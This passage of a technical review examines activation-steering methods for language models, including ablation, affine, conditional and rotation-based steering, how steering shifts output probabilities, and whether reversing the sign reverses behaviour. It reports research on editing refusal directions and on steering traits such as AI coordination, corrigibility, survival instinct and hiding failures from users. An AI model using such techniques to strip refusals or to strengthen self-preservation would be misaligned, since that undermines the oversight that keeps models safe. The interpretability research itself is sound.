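For (3, 4), a shift of about +6 gives a cosine of 0.91, and a shift of about −12 gives −0.91. To tilt the activation equally far towards each pole, the negative shift must therefore be about twice as large as the positive one.

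### Ablation and affine steering

Instead of moving the projection by a fixed distance, one can send it to a fixed place. Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

h → h − (h · u)u

Ablation sets every activation's projection on u to 0. It has no coefficient to tune, and it can't be flipped to steer in the opposite direction. Replacing u with −u changes nothing, because u appears twice and the two minus signs cancel. Unlike subtraction, ablation moves an activation at −2 up to 0, towards the positive pole.

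In the invented example, 0 happens to lie halfway between the two group means. If all the projections were 8 higher, the means would be 6 and 10, and ablation would set every projection to 0, six standard deviations below the negative mean. A fixed shift would stay the same, because it depends only on the difference between the means.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that ablation treats the zero vector as a neutral default without justification. Typical activations are often far from zero, and a model's usual level of a behaviour is rarely none. Their alternative, affine concept editing, measures from the mean of the negative examples, μ₋:

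h → h − (h · u)u + (μ₋ · u)u + αv

The first two terms ablate the direction, the third restores the negative group's average level, and the last moves the activation up from there. A coefficient of 0 now puts every activation at the negative mean (6 in the shifted example), and a coefficient of 1 puts it at the positive mean (10). The operation can still steer both ways, but the pole is chosen by setting the coefficient to 0 or 1 rather than by changing its sign.

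Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten models. In one of them, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation produced strings of digits and fragments of words, while the affine version produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in that model than in Llama 2, as one would expect if zero lay far from both groups. They print only one example of the failure, which doesn't show how common it is.

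The affine version also gave more uniform control. With plain addition in Llama 3 8B, the same coefficient affected two kinds of prompt differently because they started at different levels. Affine steering brought the two response curves close together, but they did not match exactly, and the best coefficients were about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. Every activation at the steered layer had the same projection, so the remaining difference must have come from other components of the activation. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that removing one direction does not fully erase the behaviour.

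### Moving only the activations on the wrong side

Affine steering still alters activations that were already where the researcher wanted them. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, introduce two methods that first check whether an activation needs steering. They train a linear classifier to separate positive from negative examples and use the projection at its boundary as a threshold, t. Both methods leave a token's activation unchanged if its projection is at or above t.

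Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every other token to a chosen place among the positives. If p₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive projections, the rule is

h → h + (p₊ + ασ₊ − p)u, if p < t

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the activation across the boundary instead:

h → h + 2α(t − p)u, if p < t

At α = 1, the activation ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. A smaller α moves it part of the way to that point, and a larger α moves it past.

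The next table applies each operation to the original example, with group means at −2 and +2 and the boundary at 0.

| Operation | From −2 | From −0.5 | From +0.5 | From +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, α = 1 | +2 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +6 |
| Fixed shift, α = −1 | −6 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine, α = 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Target projection, α = 0 | +2 | +2 | +0.5 | +2 |
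| Mirror projection, α = 1 | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

All the methods that steer towards the positive pole give the same result for the typical negative input, but their results differ for other inputs. The target rule behaves oddly near the boundary. It moves an activation at −0.5 to +2, past one at +0.5, which it leaves in place. The mirror rule barely moves activations just below the boundary.

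Changing the sign of α does not reverse either method. Under the mirror rule, a coefficient of −1 moves an activation from −2 to −6 and still leaves everything above the boundary unchanged, including the positive inputs one would want to suppress. To steer the other way, the researcher has to swap the two poles and apply the rule from the other side.

Herbster and colleagues compared the two rules with a fixed shift in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used a system prompt to instruct each model either to hide a failure from the affected user or to be dismissive of someone in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They scaled the vector so that a coefficient of 1 in the fixed shift equalled the gap between the two group means. For each method, they picked the layer and strength that most improved the trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence.

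At these settings all three methods worked on Llama, with a judge model giving scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty and 71 to 78 for compassion. The fixed shift lowered performance on all three benchmarks of unrelated capabilities, while the mirror rule preserved it best. The target rule also preserved it well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations from ordinary benchmark questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule moved many of them all the way to the positive group. The mirror rule would have moved those near the boundary only slightly.

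The conditional rules depend on the boundary being in the right place for text unrelated to the concept. Herbster and colleagues fitted the boundary to honest and dishonest replies, so neutral text may not fall on the honest side. They also steered only towards the desirable pole, so their experiments do not show how well the rules would work in the other direction.

### Rotating instead of adding

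If later layers respond mainly to the angle, one can set the angle directly. Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen's method, rotates the activation within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering direction. For the other, they compute a candidate direction at each layer, find the line along which these candidates vary most, and take the part of it at a right angle to b₁. To rotate to an angle θ, they replace the part of the activation that lies in the plane, h_P, with a vector of the same length:

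h → h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose h = (3, 4, 12), the steering direction is the first axis, and the plane consists of the first two axes. The part of h in the plane has length 5, and the whole activation has length 13. At θ = 0° the result is (5, 0, 12), with a cosine of 0.38 to the steering direction, and at 180° it is (−5, 0, 12), with a cosine of −0.38. The length remains 13 at every angle. The cosines of the two end points are symmetric about zero, although the original activation, with a cosine of 0.23, was closer to the first. As with ablation, zero may not be the midpoint between the two concepts.

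Vu and Nguyen show that addition and ablation are special cases of rotation if one restores the activation's length afterwards. Addition turns the activation towards or away from the vector by less than 180°, and ablation turns it to exactly 90° from the vector. Their method can rotate it through the full 360°. They also describe an adaptive version that rotates only activations with a positive projection, so it is one-sided like the conditional rules above.

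Vu and Nguyen steered models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from three families in 10-degree steps around a circle. They tested refusal, which in each model was strongest on one arc and weakest on the opposite arc, though the effect was small in Gemma-2-9B. Rotating within a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models. The larger models stayed coherent at every angle, but without the adaptive rule the 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide arc. Vu and Nguyen suggest that in small models the plane also contains other features, so rotating within it disturbs them too.

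On other behaviours, rotation in a fixed plane has done much worse. Xenos and colleagues tested it on seven emotions, using neutral writing tasks as prompts, and scored the strongest effect each method reached while replies remained fluent and relevant. In Llama-3.1-8B, Angular Steering scored 18.1 out of 100, compared with 16.5 without steering and 58.6 for adding the difference of means. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This may be because rotation can only redirect the part of the activation already in the plane. If that part is a twentieth of the total length, no angle can give a cosine above 0.05 with the steering direction, whereas addition has no such limit.

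Spherical rotation avoids this limit by turning the whole activation towards the steering direction. Dalili and colleagues compared one such method with addition and with MiMiC, an affine method that fits a matrix as well as a constant shift. The scores below are for TruthfulQA, whose main measure is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Unsteered | Addition | Affine (MiMiC) | Spherical rotation |
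|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 |

Rotation beat addition only in Llama, so its more careful geometry brought no general advantage. It also didn't reliably cause a smaller rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. Dalili and colleagues measured perplexity on a task of making text less toxic. In Falcon, addition raised it from 15.4 to 75.6, while rotation raised it only to 21.5. In Qwen2.5, rotation raised it from 22.2 to 68.5, while addition raised it only to 28.2.

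Dalili and colleagues' own method had the highest average truthfulness score in all four models, by margins that ranged from 0.3 points over the best rival in Falcon to 4.6 in Llama. It moves the activation in several small steps and works out a new direction at each one. It also reduces the step for activations that already lean the right way, by multiplying it by

1 / (1 + exp(2κc))

where c is the cosine with the difference of means and κ is a setting. With κ = 2, an activation with a cosine of −0.6 gets 92% of the full step, and one with a cosine of 0.6 gets 8%. This addresses the overshoot from +2 to +6 directly, though the method has other parts as well, so its results don't isolate the benefit of this one.

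### Whether the length carries the concept

Methods that preserve an activation's length are based on the assumption that only its angle carries the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear classifiers to tell positive from negative examples, one on the full activation, one on the activation scaled to length one, and one on the length alone.

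| Model and dataset | Full activation | Angle only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, truthfulness | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, toxicity | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This held even in Gemma, where lengths vary most. For these concepts, the length carries almost no information that a linear classifier can use. The test would miss a more complicated pattern, such as positive examples having either very long or very short activations, and it covers only three kinds of concept.

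The length can still affect the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine with the steering direction and then multiplied their length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The figures are perplexity on Wikipedia text, divided by the unsteered model's perplexity:

| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
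| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, a 20% increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while scores on the target behaviour changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. But a model is hardly stable when its perplexity is 84 times normal, and at a cosine of 0.3, where the text was still reasonably good, the length made almost no difference.

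They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. This seems inconsistent with RMSNorm, which removes the extra length before the next layer, so that layer gets the same input in all four columns. A more likely explanation is that later layers change the direction of a longer activation less easily, which would limit the damage they do when they respond to an activation unlike any in training.

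In another comparison from the same study, restoring the original length after an ordinary fixed shift hardly changed the results, which makes the role of length less certain. The methods did differ in how widely the angles spread. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose a single coefficient so that the average cosine hit a target, the cosines of individual tokens still varied widely, because each token's activation had started with its own length and angle.

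All their targets were positive, so subtraction remains untested. If an activation has a positive component along the direction, subtraction first makes it shorter. For example, (3, 4) shrinks from a length of 5 to 4 as the shift goes from 0 to −3, and returns to 5 only at −6. Addition lengthens it from the start. If extra length does protect the text at large angles, the protection will be stronger in one direction than in the other.

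## How the shift changes output probabilities

Premise 3 is that the model's output follows the activation's position along the direction. If so, each further push towards a pole should make that pole's words more likely. But the steered activation passes through the remaining layers, a final normalisation and the softmax before it affects the text.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) calculate how a shift changes next-token probabilities in a model simple enough to solve exactly, then compare the results with real models. They find that steering towards a concept raises the probability of the concept as a whole, but most of the individual words that express it first become more likely and then less likely as the shift grows.

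### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model divides the vocabulary into groups of equal size, each representing a concept. One example has nine tokens: three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Every context, such as "aab", contains tokens from only one group. Token z comes next with probability a(z) if it belongs to the same group as the context, and with a smaller probability, b(z), if it doesn't.

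The model has no layers. Each context has its own activation h, which training can set freely, and a matrix W turns h into logits Wh. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training has succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. This is attainable in the toy setting, where a model they trained reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible loss was about 1.3317.

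Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the assumption for large models by arguing that these models often memorise their training data. This argument is weaker because most prompts do not appear in that data. They also acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens (sycophancy, for example, does not).

### The exponential formula

Adding αv to the activation changes the logits by αWv, because W acts linearly. Since v is the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, Wv is the mean of the logits after positive contexts minus the mean after negative contexts. In a perfectly trained model, each logit equals log p(z) plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels such constants. What remains is a quantity that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the token's log-odds:

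M(z) = mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts c − mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts c

For example, a token that is 7.4 times as likely after every positive context as after every negative one has M = 2, because e² ≈ 7.4. After steering, the token's logit is log p(z) + αM(z), up to a shared constant. Exponentiating and dividing by the total gives

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′)), with the sum running over all tokens z′.

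Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before steering, and log-odds of 2, 1 and −1. At α = 1, the numerators are 0.2 · e² = 1.48, 0.3 · e = 0.82 and 0.5 · e⁻¹ = 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 2.48, gives steered probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The table shows the same calculation for other coefficients.

| Coefficient | Token 1 (M = 2) | Token 2 (M = 1) | Token 3 (M = −1) |
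|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For any two tokens, the log of their probability ratio changes by α times the difference between their log-odds. Premise 3 therefore holds exactly in this model for the relative odds of any two tokens, but not for the probability of a single token. The probability of token 2, for example, rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and then falls to 0.07.

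Under the formula, the negative examples also determine which tokens subtraction promotes. Every token in the target group has log-odds of log(a/b), which is positive. For any other token, M is −log(a/b) times the share of negative contexts from that token's group. Suppose, for the nine letters, that the next token belongs to the context's group 90% of the time and to each of the other groups 5% of the time, so that a/b is 18.

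If the target is lower case and all the negative contexts are capitals, subtracting the vector after "aab" divides the lower-case share by 18, from 90% to 5%, and multiplies the capitals' share by 18, from 5% to 90%. The remaining 5% doesn't change. These are exactly the shares the model would predict after a context of capitals. Adding the vector after a context of capitals has the reverse effect, so steering works perfectly in both directions with these negatives.

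If half the negative contexts are in capitals and half are in Greek letters, subtracting the vector after "aab" gives probabilities of 10.5% for lower case, 44.7% for capitals and 44.7% for Greek. Subtraction still suppresses lower case, but it raises both alternatives because lower case has no single opposite here.

### Words that rise and then fall

The middle token's rise and fall follows from the derivative of the formula:

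dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

Here M̄(α) is the average log-odds of the model's next token at coefficient α. As α increases, a token becomes more likely while its log-odds exceed this average and less likely once the average is higher. The average always rises with α, because steering moves probability to tokens with higher log-odds. In the three-token example, it starts at 0.2 and reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.54, where token 2's probability peaks.

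The probability of every token whose log-odds lie strictly between the lowest and highest therefore has exactly one peak, which occurs at a larger coefficient α for tokens with higher log-odds. As α increases, the probabilities of the tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising, and those of the tokens with the lowest keep falling. In the simplified model, the total probability of the tokens with the highest log-odds approaches 1 as α increases, and that of the tokens with the lowest approaches 1 as α decreases.

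The probabilities of the target concept's words peak at larger coefficients than those of other words, so over some range of coefficients the concept's words become more likely while the rest of the vocabulary becomes less likely. Above that range, the concept's words start to become less likely too. A model steered towards joy might first use "glad", "pleased" and "happy" more often, then stop using the milder words and repeat whichever one has the highest log-odds. The peaks also depend on the probabilities before steering, so the best coefficient differs between prompts.

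Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 positive texts. The negatives were either 500 texts expressing the opposite or, by default, 500 texts that the model being steered had written from an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, took the difference between the positive and negative means, and added it at every position of the prompt.

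They then followed the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most of these peaked at a smaller coefficient and then fell, while a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. The falls are more informative than the rises, because the tokens were selected for being likely under extreme steering. At middle layers, the tokens were related to the concept. For joy they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for mathematics "algebra" and "Pythagorean". For lying the match was looser, with "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

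The pattern was weaker at early layers, where the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept. At the final layer, the dominant tokens were generally those with extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts, but at intermediate layers they generally were not. The simplified model applies only W after the steered activation, so it describes steering at the end of a network better than steering in the middle, where researchers usually do it.

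### The share of the whole concept

Although its words rise and fall individually, the target concept as a whole becomes steadily more likely. Let F be the total probability of its tokens. In the simplified model,

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

The constant r is the value before steering, and ν(α) is the change that steering produces. The slope of ν is the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside it, with each token weighted by its current probability. For the target concept, the average inside is positive and the average outside is zero or negative, so F always rises with α. F follows a sigmoid in α, an S-shaped curve that is flat where F is near 0 or 1 and steep in between.

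The curve need not be a perfect S, because the slope of ν can change. In the three-token example, suppose tokens 1 and 2 make up the target concept. Their combined probability is 0.50 before steering, 0.93 at α = 1 and 0.09 at α = −1. On the scale of log(F / (1 − F)), the changes are +2.52 and −2.29. Addition has a slightly larger effect because it shifts the concept's probability towards token 1, which responds more strongly than token 2, while subtraction leaves most of it on token 2.

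If a concept's tokens all have intermediate log-odds, its probability falls toward zero as steering gets stronger in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that such concepts return to their unsteered value, but the limit of their formula is zero. The Greek letters follow this pattern of decline when the negatives are all capitals.

#### An earlier curve with the symmetry built in

von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, had already described a similar curve. They steered Llama 2 and Mistral, each in a base and a chat version, along directions for concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness. They observed that the effect grew in proportion to the coefficient until the concept was always or never present, and summarised this with the function tanh(α), which is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1.

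The fitted curve is tanh(bα) + d, where α is the steering coefficient, b sets the steepness and d moves the whole curve up or down. The tanh shape was assumed for the fit, and it hides any difference between the effects of positive and negative coefficients, because the curve is always steepest at α = 0 and equal coefficients of opposite sign always change it by equal amounts. In the formula from "Towards Understanding Steering Strength", the baseline r is inside the tanh, so it moves the curve sideways, and equal coefficients of opposite sign can change the output by different amounts.

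The size of the effect also varied greatly across concepts. For each concept, von Rütte and colleagues reported the best of the settings they tried, at the largest coefficients that kept perplexity below 10. In the base version of Mistral, the share of replies that complied with the user's request ranged from 0% at the negative end to 98% at the positive end, while the share of creative replies ranged only from 30% to 43%. They restored each activation's original length after adding the vector, so their curves don't exactly describe plain addition.

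#### Whether other concepts stay constant

The theorem appears to conflict with Park and colleagues' prediction that steering leaves off-target concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions and definitions. The definition of a concept seems to explain much of the disagreement, since Park and colleagues' result is about concepts that can vary independently. For example, suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 0.45, "queen" 0.15, "roi" 0.30 and "reine" 0.10. Adding 2 to the logits of both female words raises their combined share from 25% to 71%, while the share of French words stays at 40%.

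In the simplified model, each token belongs to exactly one concept and the probabilities sum to 1. If joy gains 20 percentage points, the other concepts must together lose 20. In a real vocabulary, some concepts are mutually exclusive in this way and others are not, so whether an off-target concept's probability changes depends on how the concept relates to the target.

#### Curves from judged text

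To measure the concept's share in real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly sigmoid, though they describe the prediction as only partly confirmed, "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and hard concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy did.

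Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. At certain coefficients, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated. In Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed much of this rise. The correction is reasonable because sadness isn't evil, but the researchers made it after seeing that the curve did not fit.

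The standard judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A curve can therefore reach 100% when the text is useless. This measure also responds very differently from the probability of a single token. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of 100 tokens in a reply has the same independent chance of being a joyful word:

| Chance per token | Replies with at least one joyful word |
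|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the chance per token tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would reduce the share of replies in which a judge sees the concept from 10% to 1%. Raising it tenfold instead, to 1%, would increase that share to 63%. A rare concept can therefore seem to respond only to positive coefficients, although both signs change the model's probabilities by the same factor. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that sampling could also explain why off-target concepts appeared constant in earlier experiments, if their words remained too rare to show up.

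### Unequal effects from the baseline alone

Because the sigmoid flattens at its ends, the effects of positive and negative steering can seem unequal even when both shift the logits by the same amount. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the one that positive steering favors has a logit 2 higher than the other, which gives it a probability of 88%. Adding 2 to the difference raises that probability by 10 percentage points, to 98%, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 38 points, to 50%. No positive coefficient could add more than 12 points, because the probability can't exceed 100%.

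The two effects are equal when measured as changes in the logit difference. A researcher who suspects that one sign works better should therefore compare these changes first. If they are equal, the asymmetry in probability comes from the baseline and would disappear with prompts that start at 50%. If they are unequal, the asymmetry needs another explanation, such as the uneven effect of normalisation described in the previous section.

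Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a similar account in terms of belief. They treat a model as if it assigned a probability to a concept c, such as "I am answering as a psychopathic character", and the remaining probability to everything else. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence. On the log-odds scale, the contributions add up:

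log(p(c) / (1 − p(c))) = b + e(N) + am

Here b is the starting level, e(N) is the evidence from N examples in the prompt, m is the coefficient, and a measures how strongly the vector acts. e(N) grows more slowly than N, so the tenth example adds less than the first. The formula from "Towards Understanding Steering Strength" reduces to the same constant shift when there are only two possible tokens.

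According to this account, the same vector can look one-sided or balanced depending on what else is in the prompt. In the following invented example, b is −4 and a is 2:

| Evidence from the prompt, e(N) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Each coefficient shifts the log-odds by 2 in every row, but only adding the direction visibly changes the probability when the prompt has no examples, and only subtracting it does when the evidence is strong.

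Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions that asked whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. The prompts contained 0 to 128 earlier questions answered in character, and the steering coefficients ranged from −10 to 10.

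Within a moderate range of coefficients, the probability of a matching answer followed a sigmoid. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed to bring out the persona, and negative steering increased it. Predictions for coefficients left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

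These correlations are high, but the researchers fitted four numbers to averages over many prompts. Leaving out some coefficients tests whether the curve predicts results at values between the others, but not whether it predicts results on a new question. A constant shift in the average is also compatible with large shifts on some questions and small or reversed ones on others. Still, the results support premise 3 for average behaviour on yes-or-no questions if the coefficient stays within a limited range. That range was about −3 to 3 for the three personas about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and about −1.5 to 1.5 for the two about nihilism.

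### The cost in predictive quality

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. In the simplified model, the increase for a single context is

log Σ p(z) · exp(αM(z)) − α Σ p(z)M(z)

For small coefficients, this is approximately ½ · Var(M) · α², where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the model's normal predictions. The approximation has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum. In the three-token example, the variance is 1.56, so the approximation is 0.78α².

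| Coefficient | Exact increase | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.91 | 7.02 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 7.02 |

The approximation gives the same size of change in the output probabilities for addition and subtraction, but the exact change is larger for addition here because token 1's log-odds are further from the average than token 3's. With a different set of tokens, the change could be larger for subtraction.

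For small coefficients, the steering effect grows roughly in proportion to α, while the increase in cross-entropy grows with α². Halving a small coefficient therefore keeps about half the effect with about a quarter of the increase in cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest coefficient at which the model still works, then choosing the coefficient below it that most strengthens the concept while keeping cross-entropy within a fixed limit. For two-way steering, a researcher would have to repeat this for negative coefficients, since the increase in cross-entropy and the point at which the model stops working may differ from those for positive coefficients.

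In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides in a U shape, then levelled off at large coefficients. Von Rütte and colleagues had earlier fitted log perplexity, which is the same quantity as cross-entropy, with a multiple of α². The newer results show that such a fit works only near zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. Strictly, the theorem applies only to a perfectly trained model. An imperfect model could start slightly away from the minimum, so a small push in one direction might improve its predictions. From the measurements, any such gain appears small. Benchmark losses and other side effects are a separate matter, because a model can predict web text slightly worse and still answer questions correctly.

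### The limit at extreme coefficients

The levelling-off comes from normalisation, which the simplified model omits. In a real transformer steered at some layer, the final logits are

W · Norm(h + αv + R(α))

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add to the residual stream. Each of those layers normalises its input, so its output stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit and eventually outweighs both h and R(α). After normalisation, only the direction of v is left, and the logits approach W · Norm(v) for large positive coefficients and W · Norm(−v) for large negative ones.

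Neither limit contains h, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. Suppose two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (−2, 1), and the steering vector is (1, 0). RMSNorm with weights of 1 turns them into (0.85, 1.13) and (−1.26, 0.63). After a shift of 100, they become (1.41, 0.05) and (1.41, 0.01), so the rest of the model produces nearly the same output for both. Premise 3 fails here because the activation's projection keeps growing while the output stops changing.

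RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its length, which is the same for v and −v, and then multiplies by fixed weights, so Norm(−v) = −Norm(v). If the model adds no bias afterwards, every logit at the negative limit is the negative of its value at the positive limit. Since probabilities are proportional to exponentiated logits, each token's probability at the negative limit is inversely proportional to its probability at the positive limit.

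The negative limit therefore gives the highest probability to whatever the positive limit makes least likely, which may not be the opposite concept. Suppose that a joy vector's positive limit gives "joyful" a probability of 0.90, "sad" 0.08 and "semicolon" 0.02. "Sad" is more likely than "semicolon" because it is also a word about feelings. Taking reciprocals and rescaling gives 0.02, 0.20 and 0.79 at the negative limit, so subtracting the joy vector makes "semicolon" four times as likely as "sad".

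Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with a coefficient of −200 for six concepts (depression, evil, impoliteness, joy, lying and apathy) and found that none of the most likely tokens was related to the concept being steered. This is consistent with strong suppression, but it is not evidence that subtracting joy produces sadness or that subtracting lying produces honesty.

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the probability of an answer that matched the persona moved towards 50% when the coefficient was outside the moderate range, even after many examples. They suggest that the model may represent belief linearly only within a limited region. The loss of dependence on the prompt may also explain this result. If the output no longer depends on the question, the model gives "Yes" the same probability every time, say 90%, and "No" the remaining 10%. "Yes" matches the persona on half the questions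 and "No" on the other half, so the average probability of a matching answer is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%. Any other split gives the same average, so a model that answers "Yes" to nearly everything can also score 50%.

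## Whether reversing the sign reverses the behaviour

Premise 4 is that shifts of equal size and opposite sign have opposite effects of similar size. If a coefficient of 1 makes a model more flattering, a coefficient of −1 should make it less flattering by about the same amount. Normalisation and the softmax are reasons to doubt this. In averages over many prompts, the two signs often have unequal effects, and which sign has the stronger effect can depend on the model, the prompt and the way of measuring.

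### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested both signs on seven behaviours. For each behaviour, the table gives the average probability of the answer letter that matches it, over 50 held-out questions, at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. "Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and "AI coordination" means siding with other AI systems over people.

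| Behaviour | 7B: −1 | 7B: 0 | 7B: +1 | 13B: −1 | 13B: 0 | 13B: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
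| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Across seven behaviours in each of two models, subtraction lowered the probability in all 14 cases, and addition raised it in 11. The two effects were less symmetric in size than in direction. Subtraction had the larger effect on five of the seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter model, while addition had the larger effect on five in the 13-billion-parameter model. The sign with the larger effect differed between the models for corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward.

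Which sign had the larger effect also depended on the measure. In the smaller model, subtracting the corrigibility vector shifted the answer letters more than adding it did. But in GPT-4's ratings of free text, subtraction lowered the corrigibility score only from 2.82 to 2.30, while addition raised it to 4.70. Two behaviours did not reverse in free text. Both signs raised AI coordination, from 0.26 to 0.58 with subtraction and to 0.94 with addition, and refusal stayed between 4.60 and 4.62. In this model, then, addition raised and subtraction lowered the free-text ratings for only five of the seven behaviours, although Panickssery and colleagues state that this happened for all seven.

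### How much the baseline explains

The flat ends of the sigmoid explain part of the pattern. In the smaller model, AI coordination and survival instinct had the lowest baselines, and they were the two behaviours that addition moved further than subtraction did.

Converting the averages to log-odds removes this effect, though only approximately, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. The changes for corrigibility in the smaller model become −1.96 and +1.74, which are nearly balanced. For refusal they are −1.37 and +1.04. The changes remain lopsided for hallucination (−1.90 and +0.75) and survival instinct (−0.33 and +1.15).

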